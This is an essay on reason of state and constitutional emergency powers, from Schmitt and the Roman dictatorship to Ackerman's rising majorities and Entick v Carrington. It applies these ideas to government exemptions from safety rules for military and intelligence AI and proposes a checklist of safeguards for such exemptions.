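Richelieu served a king whom the law barely limited. The German jurist Carl Schmitt argued that even a modern constitution cannot do without that kind of authority. In *Political Theology* (1922) he defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, meaning a danger so grave that the state suspends ordinary law to survive.

Schmitt argues that people can apply rules only in a normal situation. Lawmakers write rules for cases they can imagine, but an extreme emergency is by definition one they did not foresee, so no statute can describe it in advance or list the measures that will end it. A constitution can at most name the person who may act. That person must decide both whether an emergency exists and what to do about it. In his view, whoever makes those two decisions holds the highest power in the state, regardless of how the constitution separates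 powers.

Nobody drafting a security law in 2015 could have described the AI systems of 2026. That does not mean the law cannot limit emergency powers, because a legislature that cannot foresee a danger can still decide who declares an emergency, how long it lasts and who reviews it afterwards. Carl Schmitt would reply that these limits hold only as long as the person with the power chooses to respect them.

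Lorenzo Castellani, who teaches the history of political institutions at Luiss University in Rome, applies the same idea to current politics in Il Foglio's *Damn reason of state. It hasn't disappeared; it's back at work* (2026). He describes reason of state as a theory of order about what a government must do for the state to survive. He argues that at some point refusing to use force also becomes a decision, because it leaves the community to people with fewer scruples.

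In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend executive judgement by comparing courts with the executive, without relying on a definition as sweeping as Schmitt's. They argue that judges review the government reasonably well in normal times, when they have time and the problems are familiar. In an emergency the problem is new, the facts are secret or uncertain, and a few days may matter. Judges then know less than officials, and a mistaken ruling against the government can lead to deaths. Posner and Vermeule accept that officials make mistakes and sometimes abuse their powers, but they doubt that judges can tell the mistakes from the sound decisions, so they think courts should defer until the emergency has passed.

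On this account, legislatures do no better. *The Executive Unbound* (2010) cites the attacks of September 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008. Congress had anticipated neither, and in both cases it reacted by passing broad grants of power within weeks, largely on terms the executive had proposed. The book concludes that elections and public opinion now restrain presidents more than statutes do.

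The argument is strongest in the first days of a crisis and weakens with time. A court that cannot judge a threat on the day of an attack may judge it well a year later, when the facts are known and there is no need to decide quickly. Most military and intelligence use of AI allows time for such review, because an agency tests a system, buys it and runs it for years. The rivalry with China has also lasted more than a decade already, which leaves judges and legislators time to learn.

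### What the doctrine licenses

Four permissions follow from these arguments, and each has its own justification.

- **Secrecy.** An enemy who learns of a measure can evade it. Richelieu extended this to criticism of the government. Ballone describes a report he wrote for the case of Jacques Rondin, whom the crown imprisoned in the Bastille in 1627 on the charge of writing a libel against the king and his ministers.
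- **Speed.** Surprise deprives opponents of the means to resist, and Richelieu thought that announcing a plan and pursuing it slowly amounted to talking about it in order not to do it. This sits badly with Naudé's third condition. Richelieu himself advised ministers to sleep on any decision that could wait.
- **Departure from procedure.** Naudé held that the safety of the people excuses a prince from many small formalities of justice. The Marillac commission set aside a larger one, the accused's ordinary court.
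- **Punishment on suspicion.** A government that waits for proof may get it too late, so it may detain, exclude or banish people whom it cannot convict.

A government can claim secrecy, speed or exemption from ordinary rules without claiming the others. A secret military program can follow every procurement rule, and a president can act within hours and publish the reasons the same day. Someone can therefore accept the case for speed without accepting the case for secrecy, although governments often ask for both together.

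### The argument applied to AI

For AI, the argument is most often about who sets the terms of military use. In August 2026 a federal court set aside the US Department of War's designation of the AI company Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, in a dispute over the limits the company placed on military uses of its models. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but not that it may build its product into military systems and then keep "a private veto over lawful operations". He argues that a supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk in the field even if it never intends sabotage, and that officials who answer to the public should define the terms of war, rather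 than companies that seek a profit.

Thayer's argument rests on accountability, whereas Posner and Vermeule's rests mainly on information. The government usually knows more than outsiders about a foreign army or a terrorist cell, but it may know less than an AI model's developer about how often the model makes mistakes or how it behaves in untested situations. The case for deferring to officials because they are better informed is therefore weak on those questions. Thayer's argument is unaffected, because an elected government can have the right to decide without being the best informed.

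But this argument does not establish that the executive should decide alone. Congress is also accountable to voters, and a statute on military AI would take the choice away from suppliers as effectively as a decision by the department would. Thayer agrees with the judge that the phrase "national security" cannot end judicial review, which makes his position much more moderate than Richelieu's.

A second version of the argument is about rivals. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and that authoritarian governments were already using stolen AI to strengthen their armies and intelligence services. The following month, OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. The reasoning resembles Richelieu's point about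 conspirators, in that a government waiting for proof that a rival has a decisive system will get it only when the rival uses the system.

A third version of the argument is that the leading laboratories are security assets. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington should treat protecting them as its own responsibility, not a private business decision. A foreign service that steals a finished model gains much of what its developer spent years and billions of dollars to build, and the developer's losses may be far smaller than the country's. The developer therefore has too little reason to pay for protection against a hostile state.

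The last two versions of the argument tend to support different policies. Fear of rivals is usually an argument for fewer rules on AI companies, while the need to protect laboratories is an argument for more, such as compulsory security standards. Either argument can leave the choice to the president. An official who accepts both could exempt a company from a safety rule and later use compulsory powers against it.

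### Whether deregulation makes a country safer

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes the argument from rivalry on its own terms. He grants that AI raises real security problems but questions whether removing safety rules solves them. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that an extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. In 2025 the House of Representatives came close to writing this belief into law when it passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the moratorium never took effect.

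Abiri identifies three assumptions behind the policy and rejects each. The first is that a country keeps the lead it gains. He replies that AI capabilities spread quickly, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. He thinks it makes no sense to give up lasting safeguards for a lead that lasts only months.

The second assumption is that regulation slows innovation. Abiri answers that clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies and investors. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation, where a review of the evidence found generally small effects on competitiveness. Unlike limits on factory emissions, testing before release may delay an AI model, so this is the weakest part of his case.

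The third assumption is that going faster makes a country safer overall. Abiri argues that deregulation creates dangers over three periods. In the near term, it removes the disclosure and liability rules that restrain cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation. In the medium term, it removes checks that keep small groups from getting biological weapons, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. In the long term, it encourages states to race towards systems they cannot control. Each country that drops its safeguards gives the others a reason to do the same, which leaves them all more exposed.

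A defender of the policy could answer that a brief lead may still decide a war, and that a country's own safety rules do not bind its rivals. The first argument is somewhat persuasive in a crisis. The second does not address domestic dangers. A criminal can use an American model against an American hospital whatever China does.

Abiri's argument concerns what the government should decide, and a president persuaded by it could use executive power to tighten safety rules. But it weakens the case for deference, because outsiders can often check officials' claims that a safety rule harms security. A judge or legislator needs no secret intelligence to ask whether screening DNA orders slows AI development, or how long technical leads have lasted. The argument also applies less to exemptions for an army's own systems than to freeing the whole industry, where far more people would have access to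 the dangerous capabilities.

### A judge in his own cause

The oldest objection to executive judgement is that it makes the ruler a judge in his own cause, because the person who wants the power decides whether the danger justifies it. Naudé recognised the problem and required the prince to act as a judge and not as a party, but this condition is only an instruction to behave well. Richelieu relied on the good conscience of ministers and on minds acute enough to infer the future from the present. Montesquieu found this absurd, writing that Richelieu asks so much of princes and ministers that "only an angel could have so much attention, insight, firmness, knowledge" (quoted in the Dictionnaire Montesquieu).

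A better reply from Schmitt's followers is that somebody always has the last word. If a court decides whether an emergency exists, it is judging the extent of its own power, and the court has become the sovereign instead. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects a perfectly neutral judge, but a poor one to someone who only wants the decision reviewed by people who gain nothing from the emergency. Schmitt's own career also counts against it. After Hitler had political rivals killed in the summer of 1934, the government passed a law declaring the killings legal, so execution came before sentence, as in Naudé. Schmitt published an article defending Hitler as the supreme judge of the nation.

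Posner and Vermeule reply that political pressure restrains the executive, a task Naudé left to conscience. A president who raises false alarms loses public trust, and with it the ability to act in the next emergency. Presidents who want to be believed can appoint members of the other party or submit to an independent commission. These pressures are real, but they depend on the public learning what the government did. Voters can judge a war or a mass arrest, but not an intelligence agency's use of a model that the agency has never disclosed.

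### The interest of the state and the interest of its officials

The other old objection is that people in office confuse the state's interest with their own, and both French cases support it. After Concini's death the crown executed his widow as a witch, and the couple's property went to the Duke of Luynes, the king's new favourite. Marillac's family had tried to remove Richelieu from office, and Marillac was executed after a trial in Richelieu's house. The king and the cardinal may have acted from a sincere fear of civil war, but both decisions also made someone in power richer or safer.

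Naudé and Richelieu knew that this discretion could be abused. Naudé distinguished coups for the public good from those that served only the people who carried them out, and he noted that ministers often used their master's authority for private ends without his knowledge. Richelieu wanted kings to punish such ministers severely. He saw no such problem with the king himself, because he thought a prince's reputation and the public interest had the same end.

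That last claim contains the strongest reply to the objection. A ruler usually falls with the state, and an elected leader who ignores a real threat will probably lose office, so those who govern have good reason to protect the country. Their rivals have interests of their own too, since AI companies want revenue and legislators want to be re-elected. But the interests of ruler and state coincide most closely when an enemy is at the border, and they diverge when the supposed danger is a critic, a leak or an embarrassing failure. An agency that has bought an unreliable AI system, for example, has reasons unrelated to foreign spies to keep the test results secret.

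Castellani defends the doctrine but takes the objection seriously. In Il Foglio, he describes Donald Trump's politics as a case in which the state becomes identified with one leader and his bloc, and force becomes a way to defend them against institutions that obstruct them. He asks which limits a government may not cross even when necessity seems to demand it, but does not name any.

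## The case for emergency powers held within a constitution

Some writers who have answered Castellani's question about which limits a government may not cross agree with Naudé that certain dangers call for exceptional powers. But they disagree with him about who should control those powers and for how long. They think a constitution can settle in advance who declares an emergency, what the person in charge may do and when the power ends. Their oldest example is the Roman dictatorship.

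### The Roman dictatorship

Two consuls headed the Roman Republic for a year at a time, and each could veto the other. Devereaux (2022) explains in *Collections* that when a war or revolt was too urgent for this arrangement, the Senate advised the consuls to name a dictator. A consul could choose anyone except himself. The dictator took office for a stated task, usually a military campaign, and served until he finished it or six months had passed, whichever came first. Cincinnatus, the most famous dictator, stepped down after fifteen days in 458 BC.

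A Roman dictator was free of most of the checks on a consul. Clinton Rossiter's *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), a study of emergency government in Rome and four modern democracies, explains that no colleague could veto him and no citizen could appeal his sentences. But he depended on the Senate for money and could not start an offensive war. Devereaux adds that he could not make laws alone, and that the other magistrates stayed in office.

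A Roman dictator's task also limited his power. In 363 BC a consul appointed Lucius Manlius dictator to perform a religious rite meant to end a plague. Manlius behaved as if he had a full military command, and the tribunes, who protected the common people, forced him to resign. In 494 BC the dictator Manius Valerius, whose task was military, told the Senate that his powers could not settle a quarrel between the classes and left office early.

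Devereaux counts about 85 terms served by Roman dictators between 501 and 202 BC and finds that no dictator seized the state. He thinks they lacked the means, because their soldiers were citizens, a six-month term was too short to win an army's personal loyalty, and the other magistrates could refuse to cooperate. But Rossiter identifies at least four dictators whose task was to suppress civil unrest, and he believes the patricians, the hereditary upper class, used them against everyone else. The early evidence is also weak, because much of it comes from Livy, who according to van den Berge in *Aims and Methods of Legal History* wrote mainly to give readers examples of good and bad character.

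After 202 BC the Romans appointed no dictators for 120 years, probably because their wars had moved overseas, where provincial governors already had wide powers. Lucius Cornelius Sulla revived the title in 82 BC, just after taking Rome with an army. On his orders, an official whose only job was to hold elections proposed a law naming him dictator, and the assembly passed it while Sulla's soldiers were killing his opponents. His task was to reform the constitution, which no earlier dictator had been allowed to touch, and his term had no fixed end. Julius Caesar went further and became dictator for life in 44 BC, about two months before his assassination.

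### Machiavelli's defence of the office

In his *Discourses on Livy*, written in the 1510s, Niccolò Machiavelli argued that the office of dictator had not caused Caesar's tyranny, as some writers claimed. Caesar's power did not come from his title, Machiavelli reasoned, and a man that powerful would easily have found another title if this one had not existed. He added that the dictators whom Rome appointed by its ordinary procedure had always served it well.

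Machiavelli's main argument is that breaking the law sets a harmful precedent even when it works. A republic's ordinary institutions are slow because councils and magistrates need one another's consent. If the law provides no faster method, the republic must break its laws or perish in a sudden crisis. If it breaks them, people get used to seeing the law broken for good ends, and sooner or later somebody uses the same excuse for bad ones. He therefore wanted the law to provide for every emergency in advance.

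Naudé's prince leaves this kind of precedent. But Machiavelli also admitted that the Roman dictatorship was safe partly because the Romans were still uncorrupted, and a statute cannot guarantee that. Van den Berge, following the legal historian Marc de Wilde, argues that informal restraints controlled the dictator, not formal legal ones. If so, a modern state cannot expect Rome's results just by copying the six-month limit. The limit probably still helped the informal restraints work, since a dictator who stayed for a seventh month could not have claimed a right to.

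### Locke on prerogative

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke allowed the executive to act for the public good where no law applies, and sometimes against the law, which Machiavelli wanted to avoid. Locke called this power prerogative. He argued that it was needed because legislatures do not always sit, are too large to act quickly, and cannot foresee everything. Applying a law strictly can also do harm. Locke's example is a fire that will spread unless somebody pulls down an innocent man's house.

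Locke argued that a ruler holds prerogative in trust from the people, so they can limit it by law without taking anything that belonged to the ruler. He also warned that the reigns of good princes are the most dangerous to liberty, because people let good princes act without legal authority and worse successors then claim the same freedom as a right.

Locke asked who should judge whether a ruler has used prerogative properly. He thought people can usually tell by whether the act tends to their good or their harm. But if a ruler decides when the legislature meets and uses that control against it, "there can be no judge on earth" between them. The people may then "appeal to heaven", which in practice means resisting by force. Locke did not expect this to cause constant disorder, because the people would not act until a majority felt the wrong and had grown tired of it.

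That is a remedy against tyranny, but it does little for one person unlawfully detained or for a minority whose mistreatment most people accept. Later defenders of constitutional emergency powers have mostly tried to supply the judge on earth that Locke could not find.

### Friedrich and Rossiter after Weimar

The constitution of Germany's Weimar Republic (1919–1933) shows how easily an attempt to hold emergency powers within a constitution can fail. Its Article 48 let the president take whatever measures were necessary to restore public order, including temporarily suspending basic rights. Parliament could demand that he revoke the measures, but he could dissolve parliament. In 1933, Hitler based his first decrees on Article 48.

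Carl Friedrich, a German-born political scientist at Harvard, asked in *Constitutional Reason of State* (1957) what a constitutional order may do to survive without ceasing to be constitutional. Benedito (2022), in *O retorno tardio da razão de Estado*, explains that Friedrich kept the phrase "reason of state" because newer ones, such as "national interest", tend to hide the use of power. Friedrich was writing during the Cold War and feared that a democracy could become authoritarian while defending itself against communism. He pointed out that fascism had itself been a response to the communist threat.

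Friedrich started from the premise that people in senior security posts often lack the knowledge to act rationally. Posner and Vermeule later defended deference on the opposite ground, that officials know most about threats. Friedrich wanted the constitution to define emergency powers clearly and to give them to someone other than the person who proclaims the emergency, and he wanted citizens to watch how the government used them. He accepted that his approach involved calculated risks, because he thought there was no security without risk.

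Friedrich placed the final limit on emergency powers at the individual's convictions, faith and dignity. He thought a constitutional state depends on protecting these, so it cannot save itself by attacking them. This clearly rules out punishing people for their beliefs. It gives less guidance on surveillance, which can leave beliefs alone and still make people afraid to voice them.

Rossiter offered more practical tests. He believed that every democracy needs something close to a dictatorship when its survival is at stake, and he listed eleven criteria for keeping it constitutional:

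1. The state and its constitutional order cannot be preserved without it.
2. The people who will hold the power do not decide to begin it.
3. The government provides for its end before it starts.
4. Every use of the power has a basis in law.
5. No right or procedure gives way further than the crisis requires.
6. The measures are temporary.
7. People from every group that supports the constitution take part in running it.
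8. Officials answer afterwards for what they did.
9. The people who hold the power do not decide when it ends.
10. It ends when the crisis does.
11. The country then returns as nearly as possible to its earlier form of government.

Rossiter did not expect any government to meet all eleven criteria. Even Abraham Lincoln, whom he considered the greatest constitutional dictator, broke one by appointing himself. Rossiter found that every use of emergency powers had left the state permanently stronger. He accepted this increase in power because he thought it better for a state to become one-tenth of a dictatorship than to lose its constitution altogether.

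He proposed that a US president should be able to declare an emergency provisionally, with an immediate vote in Congress to confirm it, and that only Congress should be able to end it. (Congress adopted a much weaker arrangement in the National Emergencies Act of 1976.) But he also wanted to leave the president's inherent emergency power untouched, which undermines the proposal because a president who lost the vote could continue under that power.

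William Quirk, who wrote the introduction to the 2002 edition of Rossiter's book, noticed a different problem. Most of the criteria assume that normal life will soon return, but the government had said from the beginning of the war on terrorism that it might not.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a temporary emergency regime that becomes harder to renew the longer it lasts. He assumed that attacks like those of September 2001 would recur, and he wanted an alternative to the harsher permanent laws he feared politicians would pass after each one. *This Is Not a War*, his reply to critics, describes the danger as a permanent and broad destruction of fundamental rights.

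The executive may act alone for a week or two, while the legislature meets and debates. The emergency then lapses unless a majority approves it, and each later renewal needs a larger share of the votes. The numbers below are for a chamber of 100 where everyone votes.

| Stage | How long it lasts | Votes needed | Votes that can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive acts alone | A week or two | None | None |
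| First approval | Two to three months | 51 | 50 |
| First renewal | Two months | 60 | 41 |
| Second renewal | Two months | 70 | 31 |
| Every later renewal | Two months | 80 | 21 |

Suppose the governing party has 55 of 100 seats. It can pass the first approval alone, but it needs five votes from other parties for the first renewal, fifteen for the second and twenty-five for each one after that. If the executive acts alone for two weeks and each approval lasts two months, the 80-vote requirement begins after about six and a half months. From then on, 21 legislators can end the emergency at any renewal vote by withholding their support.

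Under an ordinary majority rule, a government that controls the chamber can renew an emergency indefinitely, and legislators rarely want to take the blame for ending one just before an attack. France declared an emergency in 2015 and kept renewing it for about two years. Under Ackerman's rule, the government must persuade its opponents as well. He would also give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, so the people whose votes the government needs would have access to the facts. South Africa's constitution has a milder version of the scheme, in which the first extension needs a majority of the National Assembly and every later one needs 60 percent.

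A small minority could end an emergency while the danger is still real, but the government would keep its ordinary police and military powers and could declare a new emergency after a new attack. A more serious weakness is that a government with 55 votes may be able to avoid the scheme by passing the same powers as a permanent statute. Rising majorities therefore work only if courts or the constitution prevent that. AI law already allows permanent exemptions, because legislators need to approve a scope exclusion such as Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act only once.

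### The derogation clauses in human rights treaties

Two treaties apply similar ideas to whole states. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, both let a government depart from some of its obligations in an emergency. They share four main conditions.

The emergency must threaten "the life of the nation". The Covenant also requires the government to proclaim it officially, which stops a state from claiming years later that it had been in an emergency. Article 15 does not require a proclamation.

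Even in a real emergency, a government may depart from its human rights obligations only as far as the situation strictly requires, and it must still respect its other duties under international law. Britain's highest court applied the strict necessity test in the 2004 Belmarsh case, on the detention of foreign terrorism suspects. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights adds that the measures may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion.

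Under the Convention, a government must tell the Secretary General of the Council of Europe what emergency measures it has taken and why, and report when they end. Under the Covenant, it must inform the other states that are party to the treaty through the UN Secretary-General.

Both treaties list rights that no emergency can suspend. These include the right to life, although the Convention allows for deaths from lawful acts of war, and protection from torture, slavery and retroactive criminal punishment. The Covenant's list is longer and includes freedom of thought, conscience and religion, which comes close to Friedrich's limit.

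Neither list includes privacy, free expression or freedom of assembly, the rights that AI surveillance is most likely to affect. For most uses of AI, protection therefore depends on the test of strict necessity.

The treaties lack two safeguards that Rome had. Neither treaty sets an end date for a derogation or requires anyone outside the government to approve it at the start. The European Court of Human Rights can review a derogation later, but it generally gives governments wide latitude in deciding whether an emergency exists.

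### A checklist for AI exemptions

No single model contains every safeguard. The Roman dictatorship had a stated task, a separate appointment and a time limit. Ackerman's proposal makes renewal harder, the treaties add notification and a core of rights that cannot be suspended, and Rossiter insists that officials answer for their acts afterwards. The failure of Article 48 suggests that the people using a power should also be unable to dismiss the people who oversee it.

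| Design feature | What an AI exemption would contain |
|---|---|
| Stated purpose | The agency names the threat, the system and the duty it cannot meet in time |
| Separate approval | A judge or commissioner outside the agency decides, within a day or two of first use in urgent cases |
| Least departure | Only the named duty is relaxed, and all the others still apply |
| Protected core | Nobody can waive certain duties, such as keeping logs and naming a responsible official |
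| End by default | Permission lapses after six months at most, and each renewal needs wider support |
| Notice with reasons | The decision goes into a closed register, and the public learns how many permissions are in force |
| Secure overseers | The agency cannot dismiss them, cut their budget or refuse them access |
| Accountability afterwards | An inspector reviews the use, people it harmed can seek a remedy, and the system must comply or leave service |

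Suppose an intelligence service learns of a planned bombing and wants to search seized messages with a new model before its testing is finished. It starts the search and applies to the commissioner the next day. The commissioner relaxes the testing duty for this model and this investigation, but the service must keep its logs and have an analyst check every name the model produces. The permission does not cover using the model later to find the source of a newspaper leak, just as Manlius's appointment did not cover leading an army.

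A full parliament cannot vote on every secret use, but a committee with security clearance could apply Ackerman's rule. On a committee of fifteen, the first approval would need eight votes, and renewals would need nine, then eleven, then twelve. The government's members would soon need support from the opposition.

Such an exemption would be a derogation, and the EU AI Act's two derogations already contain several of its features. But most security uses of AI are routine. An army may run the same translation system for ten years, and if it has to declare an emergency every six months, the renewals will become a formality. For routine work, a legislature would do better to pass a permanent law with testing and oversight rules suited to secret agencies. It could then keep the derogation for urgent departures from that law.

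### Whether the executive ends up running the safeguards

Critics of this approach argue that its safeguards have little effect in practice, because the executive operates them in a crisis. Some of their best evidence comes from Rossiter, who concedes that the people who hold crisis powers seem always to be the ones who decide that a crisis exists, whatever the constitution says. A disciplined party majority will usually confirm what its leaders have decided, and he thought courts were powerless to stop them.

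Miller (1986) reaches a similar conclusion about the United States in *Constitutional Reason of State*, an encyclopedia entry that shares its title with Friedrich's book. He finds no criteria for deciding whether a government has validly invoked reason of state. The Supreme Court has deferred to the president and Congress, with rare exceptions such as its 1952 ruling against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Miller argues that judges who weigh liberty against the interests of society do not explain how they measure either, so their approval mainly makes the executive's decision look lawful. Another encyclopedia article, *Crisis Government*, warns that emergency provisions in force for a long time can be used to overthrow the constitution while appearing legal.

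Defenders can reply that some safeguards need much less cooperation from the executive than others. To end an emergency power, a court has to find the government wrong, and judges dislike doing that while the danger lasts. An expiry date ends the power without such a finding. At the first renewal under Ackerman's scheme, 41 of 100 legislators can end the power by withholding their votes, without having to prove that the threat has passed. A determined leader could ignore the result, as Sulla would have done. But soldiers, officials and contractors would then know that their orders had no legal basis, and some would refuse them. An AI company whose permission to supply an untested model had lapsed would have to consider its own legal liability.

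The reply is weaker for safeguards that depend on facts. The agency holds nearly all the evidence on whether a threat is real and whether a particular model is necessary to meet it. It writes the application, classifies the supporting documents and keeps the logs. A commissioner who sees only the agency's summary can check that the application is complete, but cannot tell whether the emergency is genuine.

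## The case against any exemption from ordinary law

The third view of exemptions is that the state has no security powers beyond those the law gives it. An official who detains somebody or searches a house must therefore name the rule that permits it, whether or not the emergency is genuine. English lawyers made this argument in court in 1627 and lost, but won with it in 1765.

### The Five Knights and the Petition of Right

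Charles I demanded a loan from his taxpayers without Parliament's consent. According to a manuscript account, MPESE's *The Arguments Made in the Greate Case of Habeas Corpus*, a man assessed at £20 in land had to lend the king £20. Some gentlemen refused, and the king kept them in prison for about nine months. Five knights asked the Court of King's Bench for a writ of habeas corpus, which requires a jailer to explain why he is holding a prisoner. *The Case of the Five Knights, before the Court of King's Bench* reports that the warden of the Fleet prison said he held Sir Walter Erle by the king's "special commandment" and gave no other cause.

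John Bramston, who represented one of the knights, argued that a court could not judge an imprisonment without knowing the reason for it. He said that if the court accepted the warden's answer, the king could hold anyone for life and no court could help. John Selden, who represented another, relied on Magna Carta, which forbids imprisoning a free man except by the judgment of his peers or the law of the land. Selden said that "the law of the land" had to mean a formal charge, because the clause would have achieved nothing if the king's command were enough.

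Attorney General Robert Heath replied that the king was the source of all justice and did not have to answer to his own judges. He said that when a king gave no cause for an imprisonment, the courts had always assumed a matter of state that it was too early to reveal. Heath admitted that some prisoners might suffer wrongly, but said this was no reason for a court to free them all. He told the knights to petition the king. Chief Justice Nicholas Hyde agreed that the court must presume a matter of state, "which we cannot take notice of", and sent the knights back to prison.

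The judges treated the king's silence as a sign of secret danger, which was very generous to him. The knights had refused to lend money, and nothing in the warden's answer suggested a plot or an invasion. The presumption gave the king a good reason never to explain an arrest.

Parliament responded with *The Petition of Right*. It complained that judges had returned men to prison without any charge they could answer, and it asked that no free man be held in this way again. It made no exception for matters of state. It also objected to the king's use of martial law against soldiers and sailors, partly because some offenders had escaped punishment by claiming that only martial law applied to them, and ordinary officials had then declined to prosecute. The official notes date the king's assent to 7 June 1628.

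The king soon found a way around it. By Easter term 1629, according to the law reports in Rushworth's *Appendix*, another prisoner, William Strode, was before the King's Bench on a habeas corpus. This time the Crown gave a cause, contempt and stirring up sedition, but in terms so general that Strode could learn little from them about what he had to answer.

### Entick v Carrington

In October 1762 a London bookseller, Jonathan Scott, informed on the writers of the *Monitor*, a weekly paper hostile to the government. The report of *Entick v. Carrington* in Howell's State Trials reproduces his statement. He named John Entick and a lawyer, Arthur Beardmore, and said he believed that an issue about Sejanus, the hated minister of a Roman emperor, was really about Lord Bute, the king's chief minister.

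On 6 November Lord Halifax, a secretary of state, signed a warrant ordering four royal messengers to bring in Entick with his books and papers. The warrant named Entick but did not specify which papers. Five days later the messengers entered his house through the open door, searched for four hours, read what they chose, and took Entick away with some of what they had read. They released him on 17 November.

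Entick waited to sue the messengers for trespass until the government had begun to lose cases over its raids on another opposition paper, the *North Briton*, as the London Review of Books' *Entick v. Carrington* (2016) recounts. The jury set the damages at £300 and left the judges to decide whether the search was lawful.

The messengers' lawyers first relied on a statute that protected constables who carried out a magistrate's warrant. Lord Camden, the chief justice, held that the statute did not cover a secretary of state or his messengers. The messengers had also disobeyed the warrant, because they took no constable with them and delivered the papers to Halifax's law clerk instead of to Halifax.

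They therefore had to defend the warrant itself. Camden started from the rule that entering someone's property is a trespass, however small the damage, unless the person who entered can show a law that allows it. If the law books were silent, the messengers lost. Their lawyers could not cite a rule, so they offered four other arguments:

- **Long practice.** Secretaries of state had often issued such warrants since the Revolution of 1688. Camden answered that the habits of one office could not make public law.
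- **Nobody had objected.** Camden attributed this to fear, and said that a few frightened booksellers could not settle the law for everyone else.
- **The law allowed searches for stolen goods.** In those searches, Camden replied, the owner had to swear that a theft had happened and where the goods were, attend the search, and answer for it if he was wrong. A messenger who seized papers needed no such evidence and could take everything.
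- **State necessity.** The lawyers said that government could not control sedition without the power. Camden replied that the common law "does not understand that kind of reasoning", and that it made no distinction between offences against the state and other offences.

Camden added that if the king himself had no power to declare when reason of state justified breaking the law, his judges certainly had none. He recalled that Parliament had impeached the judges who accepted a similar plea over Ship Money, a tax that Charles I raised without Parliament's consent. He said that if Parliament now thought these searches necessary, it could revive the Licensing Act, an expired statute that had allowed narrower searches.

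Camden also refused to uphold the warrant by adding safeguards, such as a witness or an inventory of the papers. He said that a judge who made an unlawful power acceptable by attaching conditions to it would be legislating. Rossiter and Ackerman concentrate on the conditions, but Camden thought no condition a judge could add would make up for the lack of a law authorizing the warrant. The court held the warrant illegal and void.

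The outcome of *Entick v Carrington* is more certain than the wording of Camden's judgment. Francis Hargrave, who edited the full judgment, printed it from a friend's copy and believed that Camden had burned the original. Lincoln's Inn, a society of barristers in London, dates Hargrave's report to 1781 and notes that two manuscript reports written closer to the time of the case lack Camden's most famous remarks. The case also leaves officials more freedom than its reputation suggests. In *Was Entick v Carrington a Landmark?*, Endicott argues that the decision rests on a conservative idea of the constitution, in which the law limits public authorities but does not specify all their powers.

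Entick's case only partly helps the argument against modern exemptions. Camden was protecting property, and he accepted that "the eye cannot by the laws of England be guilty of a trespass". An agency that runs a model on images from a public street, or on data it has bought, does not enter anyone's house. Camden would also have obeyed a statute. He stopped the executive from exempting itself, but legislators wrote the exemption in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act.

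### Dyzenhaus on black holes and grey holes

The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus extends the argument to legislatures. In *The Constitution of Law*, written after the attacks of September 2001, he describes a "legal black hole" as a situation in which no law controls what the state does to a person. His best-known example is the prison at Guantánamo Bay, which the US government claimed was beyond the reach of the federal courts. In a "grey hole", some legal procedures exist, but they are too weak to restrain the government. For example, a detainee may get a hearing but no real chance to contest the case against him.

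Dyzenhaus thinks grey holes do more harm than black ones, because they let a government claim that it is acting lawfully. Judges who want to support the government must find legal authority for its actions, so they read drastic powers into vague statutes and accept thin procedures as fair. He sees this in *Hamdi*, a 2004 case in which the leading opinion of the US Supreme Court treated a general authorisation to use force as permission to detain a citizen, and in scholars' attempts to rehabilitate *Korematsu*, the wartime ruling against Japanese Americans. He argues that the longer such an exceptional regime lasts, the more of its lawlessness spreads into the ordinary legal system.

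Dyzenhaus's *Constitution of Law* also finds a contradiction in Ackerman's scheme of rising majorities. Ackerman gives judges a small role during an emergency because they have usually deferred to the executive. Yet he relies on the same judges to resist a president who ignores the scheme altogether.

Dyzenhaus accepts departures from ordinary procedure in some cases. He describes Britain's Special Immigration Appeals Commission, an expert tribunal that reviewed the detention of foreign terrorism suspects, as an attempt to solve a real problem, and he wants governments to experiment with such bodies. This brings him close to the constitutional view in practice. The difference is that he thinks legislatures have a duty to keep emergency measures under effective legal control, even where no written bill of rights requires it.

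Vermeule (2009), in *Our Schmittian Administrative Law*, replies that black and grey holes are built into American administrative law and that removing them is impracticable. He may well be right that some will always remain, but that does not make every new one necessary. A legislature writing an AI law can still choose how much to exempt.

Dyzenhaus's argument also counts against some of the alternatives to a scope exclusion. An exclusion at least makes clear that the safety law does not apply. If a regulator instead approves whatever an agency submits, the agency can describe an unchecked system as approved.

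### Breaking the law openly

The legal scholar Oren Gross shares the worry that emergency measures seep into ordinary law, but he proposes a different remedy. As Dyzenhaus explains, Gross rejects the two usual approaches. He thinks it naive or hypocritical to say that ordinary law is enough, because constitutional arguments have rarely restrained a government in a crisis. He also thinks it dangerous to adapt the law to emergencies, because the adaptations outlast the crisis.

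Gross would leave the law as it is and let officials break it when they believe this is necessary to protect the public. They would have to disclose publicly what they had done. Courts, the legislature or the executive would then decide whether to ratify the act, and officials who cannot predict that decision have a reason to hesitate before breaking the law.

Campagna's *Raison d'État* quotes Montesquieu telling magistrates who have to step outside the law to return to it as soon as possible. Machiavelli would have objected that people get used to seeing the law broken for good ends. Gross answers that an official who publicly admits to breaking a rule confirms that the rule still exists, whereas a permanent emergency statute lets later officials do the same thing without admitting anything.

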